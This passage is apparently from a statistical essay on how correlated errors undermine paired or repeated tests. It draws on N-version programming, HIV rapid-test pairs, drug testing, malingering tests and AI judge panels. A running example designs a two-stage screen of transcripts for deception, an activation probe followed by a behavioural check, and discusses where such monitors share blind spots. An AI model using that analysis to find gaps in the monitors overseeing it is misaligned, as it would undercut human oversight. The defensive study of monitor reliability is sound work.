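Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, puts the number expected from independent failures at about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In an extreme case from Knight and Leveson's table of shared failures, one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia program failed, though chance would have produced less than one shared failure.

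Some of the shared faults were mistakes that any programmer might make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

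Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students objected to the experiment, arguing that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and different faults can cause that. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA study, whose team included one of the critics, had tested for it in 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

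Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics supposed. They had tested one small problem, and they concluded only that predictions based on independence could be far too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless.

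AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

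Using programs written by different agent systems helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. When the same agent system had written both programs, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. When different systems had written them, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) did.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not the ones that many programs shared.

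### Repeating the same test

Repeating the first test is the easiest way to add a second one, but it is also the most likely to produce the same mistakes. Balayla's formula for repeated positives assumes that the repeated tests are independent. Fanshawe and colleagues published stool-test data that can be used to check the formula against real repetitions.

In those data, 9 of the 138 patients with a positive first test had bowel cancer, a PPV of 6.5%. With the first test's error rates, the formula gives a PPV of about 40% after two positive results, 85% after three and 98% after four. But 8 patients with cancer and 63 without it tested positive twice, so the actual PPV after two positives was about 11%. These PPVs are calculated from the published table and are rough because only ten patients had cancer. However, the gap between 40% and 11% comes from the false positives that recurred and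 does not depend on the cancer cases.

The likelihood ratio also shows the loss. The first positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by about nine. According to the formula, the second should have done the same, but it multiplied them by only 1.8.

The stool test detects blood, and someone who is bleeding for a harmless reason may well be bleeding the next time too. Repeating the test corrects only errors that come and go, such as those from a brief bleed or a badly taken sample. Repetition corrected about half of the first false alarms. Balayla recommends leaving some time between repetitions, since biological measurements taken close together are likely to be similar. Waiting doesn't help when the cause persists, so doctors follow a positive stool test with a colonoscopy, which lets them look for the tumour itself.

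### Two rapid tests for HIV

Using two tests from different manufacturers can also amount to running the same test twice. A rapid HIV test shows a line if the blood contains antibodies that bind to pieces of the virus's proteins. People without HIV sometimes have antibodies against something else that also bind to those pieces. If both tests use the same protein, the same antibodies can cause a false positive on both.

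Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, encountered this problem in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its clinics diagnosed HIV when two different rapid tests were positive, as the World Health Organization (WHO) then advised. In 2004, staff noticed that some patients still had high counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys. Staff retested these patients, and the results were negative. Closer supervision did not end the false results.

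In *The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test*, Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues (2009) followed 2,864 people who came for testing in Bukavu, of whom 365 were positive on both rapid tests. They sent 229 of these for a western blot, a laboratory test that shows which of the virus's proteins a person's antibodies bind to. It failed to confirm 24 of them, or 10.5%. Half of these 24 reacted to a single protein, gp41, which several rapid tests target. A few may have been very early infections, but the researchers give reasons to think that stray antibodies were the main cause.

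When a laboratory repeated both rapid tests on 330 of the double positives, every result matched the original, so careless testing did not cause the false positives. All 17 samples that had produced a faint line on either test were false positives, but so were 7 of the 212 with two strong lines.

The table compares the PPV in Bukavu with the PPV in a model that the WHO uses to explain its advice. The Bukavu figure in the first row was measured. The others are calculated by assuming the same error rates where HIV is less common.

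| Share of people tested who have HIV | PPV of two rapid tests, Bukavu | PPV of two rapid tests, WHO model |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 77.8% | 99.1% |
| 2% | 57.6% | not given |

Mistakes of this kind do serious harm. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* (Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien, 2013) describes 53 people in three countries whom Médecins Sans Frontières had wrongly enrolled as HIV patients. Among those with records, the false diagnosis lasted an average of 484 days. Some took drugs they did not need, and some lost their partners. After the charity added a confirmation test, it found that 10.3% of people who tested positive on both rapid tests in Bukavu were false positives, as were 7.1% at a site in Ethiopia. It found none at a site in Burundi that used a different pair of rapid tests, but only 43 people there had tested positive on both.

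A later study, *Evaluation of HIV testing algorithms in Ethiopia* (Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2015), shows how much the choice of second test matters. It covered 2,620 people, of whom 203 had HIV. The screening test, KHB, wrongly flagged 23 people. Among the candidates for the second test, STAT-PAK repeated one of these errors and Unigold repeated 16. The PPV was 99.5% when STAT-PAK followed KHB and 92.6% when Unigold did.

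All three tests had specificities of at least 99%, so each looked good by itself. STAT-PAK is more specific than Unigold, at 99.9% against 99.0%, but that explains very little of the gap. Unigold wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, so it should have repeated about 0.2 of the first test's 23 errors if its own errors were independent, but it repeated 16. All 16 people wrongly flagged by both tests were men, although men made up only 61% of the sample, and 12 came from one of the two study sites. One would expect this pattern if some unrecorded feature, more common in certain groups, were setting off both tests.

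Ethiopia's national procedure at the time used Unigold as a tiebreaker when KHB was positive and STAT-PAK negative. Unigold therefore decided the result for KHB's false positives, and false diagnoses rose from one to 16.

### Which candidate repeats the fewest errors?

Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, ran eight rapid tests on 2,780 stored samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Their screen was Determine, the usual first choice because it is cheap and very sensitive. It gave false positives on 124 of the 1,474 samples without HIV. The table shows how each of the other seven would have done as the second test. The overall rates and φ are calculated from the published counts. The rates are higher than a clinic would normally see because the collection included many doubtful samples.

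| Second test | False positive rate on all samples without HIV | Share of Determine's false positives that it repeats | φ with Determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stat-Pak | 0.7% | 5% | 0.15 |
| SD Bioline | 2.9% | 7% | 0.08 |
| Uni-Gold | 2.6% | 9% | 0.12 |
| First Response | 9.6% | 19% | 0.09 |
| Genie Fast | 6.9% | 21% | 0.17 |
| Insti | 10.2% | 23% | 0.13 |
| Vikia | 4.1% | 37% | 0.50 |

A buyer should compare candidates on the second-stage false positive rate, in the third column, and on the number of true cases each would lose. First Response makes more than twice as many false alarms as Vikia but repeats half as many of Determine's false alarms as Vikia does, so a buyer who compared the two on specificity would choose the worse partner. Choosing by φ alone would also be a mistake, because Stat-Pak has a higher φ than First Response but raises so few false alarms that it repeats the fewest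 of Determine's errors.

Kosack and colleagues then simulated whole testing procedures under the WHO's rule for places where at least 5% of people have HIV, which at the time required two positive results. The WHO's target was a PPV of at least 99%, and the rule was based on models in which tests shared no false reactions. Several combinations missed the target. In Conakry, Guinea, those that used Determine and Vikia reached only 98.3%, although each test was at least 99% specific there. In Kitgum, Uganda, combinations of Determine and SD Bioline reached only 92.7%, even though these two tests shared few errors across all six sites combined. That may be a local pattern or chance. Kosack and colleagues suspect that some overlap arises because manufacturers relabel each other's products or buy the same protein preparations, which buyers cannot easily check.

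### Why the WHO now asks for three tests

Before 2019, the WHO recommended diagnosing HIV after two consecutive positive tests where more than 5% of the population had it, and after three elsewhere. It now recommends three everywhere because the base rate among people tested is low (*Preventing HIV misdiagnosis*, 2023). About 86% of people with HIV already know they have it, so in most countries fewer than 5% of those who come for testing are infected. In the WHO's model, when 1% of those tested have HIV, two tests give a PPV of 95.4% and three give 99.9%. The third test adds less than 0.5% to the cost because few people reach it.

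In the model, the third test cuts false diagnoses from 47 per 100,000 people to about one. To do this, it has to make different mistakes from the first two, clearing about 98% of the uninfected people who tested positive on both. With real samples, false positives can overlap more than this. In the collection that Kosack and colleagues studied, 438 samples gave a false positive on at least one of the eight tests, and 62 of these did so on three or more.

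The WHO deals with this separately by advising each country to run the candidate products on the same samples before buying any, and to choose three that share few or no false reactions.

### Drug tests that read a different signal

Another approach, used in workplace drug testing, is to follow the screen with a test that measures something different. The usual screen is an immunoassay, in which antibodies bind to a drug or to the substances the body turns it into. The antibodies can also bind to other molecules of a similar shape, so some ordinary medicines cause false positives. The confirmatory test separates the chemicals in the sample and identifies them by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. A medicine that binds to the antibodies will usually have different masses from the drug, so the second test is unlikely to repeat the screen's mistake.

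In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services' mandatory guidelines for federal workplace drug testing allow the screen to be an immunoassay or another technology, but they require mass spectrometry or an equivalent method for the confirmatory test. The laboratory must run the confirmatory test on a separate portion of the specimen. If it is also positive, a physician called a medical review officer considers whether there is a legitimate medical explanation.

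The physician's review is necessary because even these two tests can share a false positive. Poppy seeds contain traces of morphine, and someone who has eaten enough of them can fail both tests. Both tests measure the morphine correctly, so a more accurate measurement cannot correct the mistake of inferring drug use from it. In 1998 the government raised its threshold for opiates from 300 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre, largely to avoid flagging people who had eaten poppy seeds.

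### Questions to ask about a second test

Measuring a different signal matters most in a second test, because it is the best protection against repeating the screen's errors. The tests have to differ at the point where the error arises. A western blot detects antibodies, just as a rapid HIV test does, but it shows the reaction to each protein separately, so a single stray antibody is not enough for a positive result. But a polygraph examiner who changes the questioning technique for a second session is still measuring bodily arousal. It helps to list the likely causes of the screen's false alarms and check whether each would also raise the second test's error rate. If it would not, the hidden-feature formula gives a covariance of zero for that cause.

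A second test may also use different material. A fresh blood sample can reveal that somebody mislabelled the first tube, which no test on the same tube can do. The laboratory in Bukavu rechecked the original plasma, so its perfect agreement with the clinics ruled out misread strips but not samples mixed up at collection. New material does little to prevent errors caused by a lasting property of the person, as the repeated stool tests show. For an AI model, new material might be its answer to a fresh question rather than another reading of the transcript the screen already scored.

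Where the two tests came from matters as much as how they are designed. Rapid HIV tests with different names may contain the same proteins, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data among the possible reasons why programs from different AI models failed together. Calibration can also lead two tests to make the same mistakes. If developers set both thresholds using the same honest cases, and those cases leave out some type of honest case, neither threshold will allow for that type. Improving both tests against the same examples is a less obvious risk. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson took a precaution of this kind by using a different acceptance test for each program.

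Finally, if the person who reads the second test knows the result of the first, the errors can become correlated even when the tests have no weakness in common, because an expectation can affect how someone reads a faint line or an evasive answer. The laboratory staff in Bukavu knew the clinics' results, which makes their perfect agreement with the clinics less impressive. The staff in the Ethiopian study did not know the first result. Suppose the two tests in the transcript example err independently, but a reader who knows a transcript has failed the screen accepts that result one time in ten without judging the transcript. The second-stage false positive rate then rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the PPV falls from 24.5% to about 10%.

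## Setting the thresholds, the order and the combining rule

Most lie tests produce a score. Even with a well-chosen pair of tests, the screener has to decide how high the score on each must be to flag a case, which test to run first, and how to combine the two results into one verdict.

### The screen's threshold

Under the series rule, a deceptive case that the screen misses never reaches the confirmatory test. In the running example, the screen catches 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, so the pair cannot catch more than 90 even if the confirmatory test is perfect. The developer can raise this limit by lowering the screen's threshold, but that also sends more honest transcripts to the confirmatory test.

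Suppose that each test's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution among honest cases and another among deceptive cases, with the same spread in both groups. The test's discriminability, *d*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Each test in the example flags 5% of honest cases and catches 90% of deceptive ones, so its threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average and 1.282 below the deceptive average. Adding these distances gives a *d* of 2.93.

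The table shows what happens when the screen's threshold moves and the confirmatory test stays the same.

| Share of deceptive transcripts the screen catches | Transcripts sent to the confirmatory test | Deceptive transcripts that fail both | Honest transcripts that fail both | PPV | PPV if φ = 0.1 among honest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,932 | 72 | 93 | 43.7% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 5,085 | 81 | 250 | 24.5% | 10.1% |
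| 95% | 10,085 | 86 | 500 | 14.6% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 27,500 | 89 | 1,370 | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The first four columns of results assume independent errors. Loosening the screen from 90% to 99% finds eight more lies but sends over 22,000 more transcripts to the confirmatory test and produces more than five times as many final false alarms. The last column is only a guide, because φ may change when a threshold moves.

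The National Research Council saw the same difficulty in polygraph screening. Following up false alarms is expensive, so an agency that starts with the polygraph will want a threshold that few loyal employees fail. Some serious security risks then pass the polygraph and are not screened further. In the council's example, 8 of the 10 spies pass at the "friendly" threshold, the one that the fewest people fail.

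A developer can also loosen one test and tighten the other. Suppose that the pair must still catch 81 deceptive transcripts. If the screen catches 95% of deceptive transcripts, the confirmatory test needs to catch only about 85% of those, so its threshold can rise. The pair then flags 301 honest transcripts instead of 250. If the screen catches 99%, the pair flags 597. Equal thresholds give the fewest false alarms when the tests are equally good and err independently. Otherwise, the best thresholds depend on the confirmatory test's error rates among transcripts that the screen has flagged. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a search for the thresholds that meet a chosen target, but it requires those conditional error rates.

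### Comparing the pair with a stricter screen

A screener can reduce false alarms at no expense by raising the screen's threshold. The fair comparison for a pair of tests is therefore the screen alone, with its threshold raised until it catches only as many liars as the pair does.

In the running example with independent errors, the pair catches 81% of deceptive transcripts. If the developer tightens the screen until it catches 81% by itself, its false positive rate falls from 5% to about 2.0%. The screen alone then flags about 2,020 honest transcripts and has a PPV of 3.8%, while the pair flags 250 and has a PPV of 24.5%. To reach a PPV of 24.5% alone, the screen would have to be so strict that it caught only 48 of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

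Shared errors reduce this advantage. If the tests still err independently on deceptive transcripts, the pair and the stricter screen perform equally well when φ among honest transcripts is about 0.37. Above that, the pair is worse. At that point, the confirmatory test clears about 60% of the screen's false alarms. If it clears only half, the developer could do better by raising the screen's threshold and saving the money spent on the second test.

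Overlap between the two tests' results on deceptive transcripts makes the comparison more favorable to the second test. With a φ of 0.5 in both groups, the two tests together catch 85.5% of deceptive transcripts and flag 2,622 honest ones. The screen alone, set to catch the same share, would flag about 3,080 honest ones.

Fanshawe and colleagues' stool-test data allow a rough check on real patients. Requiring two positive tests caught 8 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 63 patients. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a single test with its threshold set to catch 80% of cancers would wrongly flag about 55. With so few cancers, the difference between 63 and 55 means little, but there is no sign that adding the second test did better than a stricter threshold would have.

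These comparisons depend on how the scores are distributed at the extremes. If a few honest cases score very high for some reason unrelated to lying, raising the threshold will not remove them, but a second test that measures something else might.

### Which test goes first?

If both tests have fixed thresholds and neither affects the other, the series rule flags the same cases whichever test comes first. The order affects only the cost and who has to take which test.

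Changing the order of a set of tests changes the cost of screening, but it changes accuracy only if it also changes how the tests perform. For example, a screener may set a looser threshold for whichever test comes first. A liar may learn from an interview what the investigators suspect and prepare for the next test. An honest employee who has just failed a polygraph may be more nervous during the next stage. The National Research Council states that each reordering yields a new serial test with different properties. For accuracy, this does not follow from the council's own formulas, which multiply the tests' sensitivities and false positive rates, because a product is the same in any order.

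Running tests in sequence saves money because most subjects take only one. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the number of tests needed under the series rule as

*N* × (1 + share of cases that the first test flags)

compared with 2*N* if everyone takes both. The verdicts are the same. In the running example, the sequence uses 105,085 tests instead of 200,000.

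Suppose the activation probe costs 1 cent per transcript and the behavioural check costs 50 cents. Running the probe first costs $1,000 for all 100,000 transcripts, and checking the 5,085 it flags costs another $2,543, for a total of $3,543. Running the check first costs $50,000, and running the probe on the transcripts that the check flags adds $51. The second order costs 14 times as much and flags the same transcripts.

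The cheaper test should not always go first, because it may clear too few cases. Let the tests cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per case, and let them flag shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of all cases. Starting with test 1 costs *c*₁ + *q*₁*c*₂ per case, and starting with test 2 costs *c*₂ + *q*₂*c*₁. Test 1 should therefore go first if

*c*₁/(1 − *q*₁) < *c*₂/(1 − *q*₂)

Screening costs less when the first test is the one with the lower cost per transcript cleared. Suppose one test costs 30 cents and flags half of all transcripts, while another costs 50 cents and flags 5%. The first costs 60 cents per transcript cleared and the second about 53 cents. For 100,000 transcripts, starting with the more expensive test costs $51,500 in total, and the other order costs $55,000. The overlap in errors does not affect this comparison, because the number of second tests depends only on how many transcripts the first test flags.

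Invasiveness and delay matter as well as money. Doctors usually start with the less invasive test, even if it is not the cheapest per patient cleared. When a laboratory test takes days, they may prefer to run both tests at once to avoid a second wait.

### Combining scores instead of verdicts

When two tests report only yes or no, there are 16 ways to turn their results into a verdict. According to *Aggregating multiple test results*, if both tests are better than guessing, only the series rule, the parallel rule and relying on a single test are worth considering.

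Scores contain more information than pass/fail results. The series rule clears a transcript that scores extremely high on one test and just under the threshold on the other, but flags one that scores just over both thresholds, even though the first may be more suspicious. A weighted sum of the two scores can account for this.

Suppose that the tests have discriminabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, and that their scores have a correlation ρ among honest cases and the same correlation among deceptive ones. ρ measures how the scores vary together for reasons other than lying, which statisticians call noise correlation. The best weighted sum has a discriminability *d* given by

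*d*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2ρ*d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − ρ²)

This formula is easier to understand in a different form. Take the second score and subtract ρ times the first, which removes the part of the second that the first predicts. What remains has a variance of 1 − ρ², is uncorrelated with the first score within each group, and differs by *d*₂ − ρ*d*₁ between the average liar and the average honest subject. For uncorrelated scores, the squared discriminabilities add up, so

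*d*² = *d*₁² + (*d*₂ − ρ*d*₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is what the second test contributes. Two tests that each have a *d* of 2 give a combined *d* of 2.83 if ρ is 0, but only 2.31 if ρ is 0.5.

The next table applies this to the running example. The rules in each column have the same sensitivity, which is 81% when ρ is 0 and 83% when ρ is 0.5. With these thresholds, a ρ of 0.5 between the scores produces a φ of about 0.20 among honest transcripts and 0.25 among deceptive ones.

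| Rule | Honest transcripts flagged, ρ = 0 | PPV | Honest transcripts flagged, ρ = 0.5 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter screen alone | 2,020 | 3.8% | 2,480 | 3.2% |
| Series rule | 250 | 24.5% | 1,220 | 6.4% |
| Best weighted sum | 55 | 59% | 785 | 9.6% |

The weighted sum is better than the series rule in both cases, though correlation makes both much less effective. The 59% is probably optimistic because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even more than three standard deviations from the honest average, where real scores often don't.

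### How a weak second test can help

The second test adds nothing when ρ equals *d*₂/*d*₁, because the first score then contains all the useful information in the second. Its contribution grows as ρ moves away from that value in either direction, so a high correlation can help when one test is much weaker than the other.

| Discriminability of second test (*d*₁ = 2) | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
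|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₂ = 2 | 3.38 | 2.83 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.11 |
| *d*₂ = 1 | 2.61 | 2.24 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| *d*₂ = 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.71 |

Adding a second test with a *d* of only 0.5 to a first test with a *d* of 2 raises the combined *d* to 2.06 if the two scores are uncorrelated, and to 2.71 if their correlation is 0.8. With correlated scores, the second test serves as a measure of the noise in the first. If nervousness raises both scores but lying raises the second very little, a high second score is evidence of nervousness, which partly explains away a high first score. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weighted sum is the first score minus about 0.69 times the second.

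Two subjects take both tests, with scores measured in standard deviations above the honest average. The first subject scores 2.5 on both tests, and the second scores 2.5 on the first test and 0.5 on the second. Their combined scores are 0.78 and 2.16, respectively. Honest subjects average 0 on the combined score and liars average 1.66, so the second subject is far more suspicious. But a series rule with both thresholds at 1.5 flags the first subject and clears the second. Under this rule, a high score on the second test can only count as further evidence of lying, so the rule cannot use it to cancel the noise the tests share.

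Even a measure that cannot detect lies could improve one that can, if the two are correlated. Subtracting the right multiple of the useless measure from the good one reduces the good one's variance and leaves the difference between the groups intact. If the two are uncorrelated, adding the useless measure only adds noise. *Statistical analysis of a Bayesian classifier based on the expression of miRNAs* sets out this algebra for molecular measurements.

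In *Impact of correlation on predictive ability of biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) studied the same effect in models that predict disease. They proved that, for normally distributed data, zero correlation between predictors is often worse than some other value. A negative correlation helps, and a very high positive one can too. They advise looking for new predictors that are negatively correlated with the existing risk score. Data from the Framingham heart study suggested that this also holds when the measurements are not normally distributed.

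High positive correlations are a less reliable source of improvement. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, examined why 27 additional markers for ovarian cancer, many of them good predictors alone, had barely improved on the standard marker, CA125. They found that a marker positively correlated with the main one is unlikely to add much, even if it is good alone. This fits the formula, in which a fairly good marker with a moderate positive correlation contributes almost nothing. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, drew a similar rule of thumb from simulations of medical image reading. Features of equal strength combine better at correlations below 0.3, and features of unequal strength at correlations above 0.8.

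Subtracting one score from another is also risky if the correlation changes. If the weights are optimal for *d*₁ = 2, *d*₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, but ρ is really 0, the combined *d* falls to 1.36, compared with 2 for the first test alone. With these weights, the combined score beats the first test only if ρ is above about 0.57. A developer who estimates the weights on one kind of transcript should recheck them before using them on another.

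Estimating the weights takes a lot of data. The National Research Council notes that medical studies of this kind typically have at least several hundred people in each group, while polygraph field studies rarely have that many verified liars. It also warns that a combining rule will appear more accurate on the data used to build it than on new cases. The series rule has no weights to estimate, which is an advantage when confirmed lies are scarce.

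Using a weighted sum for every case also means giving every case both tests, which removes the savings from testing in sequence. A compromise is to give the second test only to cases that the screen flags, but to judge those cases on both scores, so that the second threshold varies with the first score. Fanshawe and colleagues describe another option, called "believe the extreme", in which only cases with an indeterminate first result are given the second test.

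### Many correlated checks

If two tests are not enough, a screener may add more. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much a decision-maker can learn from sources whose errors are related. They showed that *n* equally good sources with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The reason is that averaging removes independent noise but not shared noise. If each score has a variance of 1, the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of 1/*n*. With correlation, the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, which is the same as for the smaller number of independent scores given by the formula.

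As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between scores | 2 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, any number of tests is worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". This limit applies to averages of equally good scores when every pair has the same positive correlation. It does not apply to a weak test used to cancel noise, or to a third test chosen because it makes different mistakes, as the WHO's three-test rule for HIV requires.

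Even low correlations matter when there are many tests. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* modelled a panel of 40 blood markers for pancreatic cancer. Each marker detected 32% of cancers with a false positive rate of 5%, and a patient counted as positive if at least seven markers were positive. With uncorrelated markers and a panel false positive rate of 1%, the panel detected at least 99% of cancers. It detected 94% at an average correlation of 0.05 and 84% at 0.15. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the 40 markers are equivalent to about 14 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05 and six at 0.15.

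*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to panels of AI models that vote on a question. Nine models from seven developers, including the now outdated GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. The first five models were worth 90% as much as all nine.

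When nine models judged sentence pairs, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while Kohli's model of independent voting predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Judging sentence pairs is a different task from detecting lies, and people often disagree about the pairs too, but the result is a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as near-certain.

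Errors are less correlated between models from different developers than between versions of the same model, but they are still correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge, unlike Kohli's panel.

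### The dispute over malingering tests

Neuropsychologists have argued over correlated errors in a setting similar to lie detection. They assess people who report problems with memory or concentration, sometimes when compensation is at stake. They check whether someone is trying by using performance validity tests, on which most people score near the maximum. A low score suggests that the person is faking, or malingering. Because a wrong accusation is serious, researchers try to keep false positives to 10% or less, according to *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025).

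Examiners usually give several such tests, and many treat two failures as a sign of invalid results. This criterion lies between the parallel rule and the series rule. Adding tests makes it easier to meet, which raises the false positive rate.

Early calculations assumed that tests err independently. In a 2003 paper, Boone and Lu put an honest patient's chance of failing six tests, each with a 10% false positive rate, at one in a million. In 2008, Glenn Larrabee linked multiple failures to likelihood ratios, which an examiner can multiply together, as in Balayla's formula for repeated positives. If each test catches half of malingerers and wrongly flags 10% of honest patients, three failures multiply the odds of malingering by 125, but only if the tests err independently.

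In *False Positive Diagnosis of Malingering* (2013), Berthelson, Mulchan and colleagues collected correlations between validity tests from 22 samples and found an average of 0.31. They then simulated honest patients whose scores were normally distributed, with that correlation between every pair of tests. Of these patients, 11.5% failed at least two of five tests, and 17.5% failed at least two of seven. To keep the false positive rate below 10%, they recommended requiring at least three failures out of five, and more in larger batteries.

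Larrabee (2014), in *False-Positive Rates*, replied by comparing the simulation's predictions with failure rates observed in patients. The observed rates were lower, and Larrabee defended the two-failure criterion for up to seven tests. Davis and Millis, also in 2014, reported that the number of tests had no significant effect on the number of failures in 158 patients. They also found fewer failures than the simulation predicted among neurological patients with no incentive to fake.

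Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann (2014) compare the models with the data in *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests*. The table shows some of their figures for honest patients, with each test's false positive rate set at 10% in the two models.

| Source | At least 2 of 5 failed | At least 3 of 5 failed | At least 2 of 7 failed | At least 3 of 7 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
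| Model with independent errors | 8.2% | 0.9% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Simulation with correlation of 0.31 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| Larrabee's patients | 5.6% | 0% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Davis and Millis's patients | only five patients | only five patients | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Correlation barely changes the chance of two failures out of seven, but it nearly triples the chance of three. The effect is larger for stricter criteria, as it is for the series rule. In simulations, an honest patient has about a 0.2% chance of failing all five tests in a battery, roughly 200 times the chance if the tests were independent.

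Larrabee's patients failed less often than the simulation predicted, but their tests had an average correlation of only 0.063, lower than in any of the 22 samples that Berthelson and colleagues had collected. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, seven tests are equivalent to about 5.1 independent tests at a correlation of 0.063 and about 2.4 at 0.31. The two sides had therefore studied very different batteries. Even in Larrabee's data, 11% of honest patients failed at least two of seven tests, which is over the usual limit.

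The other reply has a similar weakness. Bilder and colleagues found no significant difference between Davis and Millis's results and the simulation. Nine patients had failed two or more tests, and the simulation predicted nine. But Davis and Millis estimated that each extra test raised the expected number of failures by about 20%, which compounds to 73% for three extra tests. Davis and Millis's study was too small to show that such an effect was real, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule it out.

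Larrabee, Davis and Millis were right that scores on validity tests bunch near the maximum, so a simulation with normal scores and a single correlation is a poor model of them. Bilder and colleagues concluded that no existing model could set a criterion for every battery, and that examiners should use the failure rates observed for their particular combination of tests in people similar to the one they are assessing.

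Those observed rates can mislead too if researchers remove the patients most likely to fail. In one study that Larrabee cited, researchers excluded 38% of the original sample for having an IQ below 80. Among the remaining patients with IQs between 80 and 89, the false positive rate was still 14%. In another study, researchers defined the honest group partly by excluding anyone who failed two or more validity tests, then used that group to measure how often honest patients fail other validity tests.

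## Measuring how often two tests err on the same cases

To predict the PPV of a pair of tests, a screener needs to know how often both flag the same honest case. The screener cannot calculate this from the tests' separate error rates, and so has to give both tests to the same cases and count the honest ones that both flag.

### Start with cases known to be honest

Shared false positives come only from honest cases, so a screener can count them without having caught any liars, which helps when liars are rare. The stool-test study that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed had 1,299 patients without bowel cancer and only ten with it. Using a model that allowed for cancers missing from the hospital records, they estimated φ at 0.48 among patients without cancer, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.56. Among patients with cancer they estimated 0.56, but the interval ran from 0.07 to 0.93. Under the series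 rule, PPV depends mostly on the overlap among honest cases. These correspond to the patients without cancer, for whom the estimate was much more precise.

A developer measuring the overlap between two tests' errors needs evidence of honesty that comes from neither test. If the developer assembles honest transcripts by discarding any that the screen flags, the screen has no false positives left for the confirmatory test to repeat, and the overlap appears to be zero. Discarding transcripts that fail a third test can also hide shared errors, if that test tends to misjudge the same cases.

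### How HIV programmes look for shared errors

WHO's *Toolkit to optimize HIV testing algorithms* provides a standard protocol, a results database and a budget template for the comparisons that countries are meant to run before buying rapid HIV tests. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines the results from 14 countries that ran these comparisons with WHO support between 2020 and 2023.

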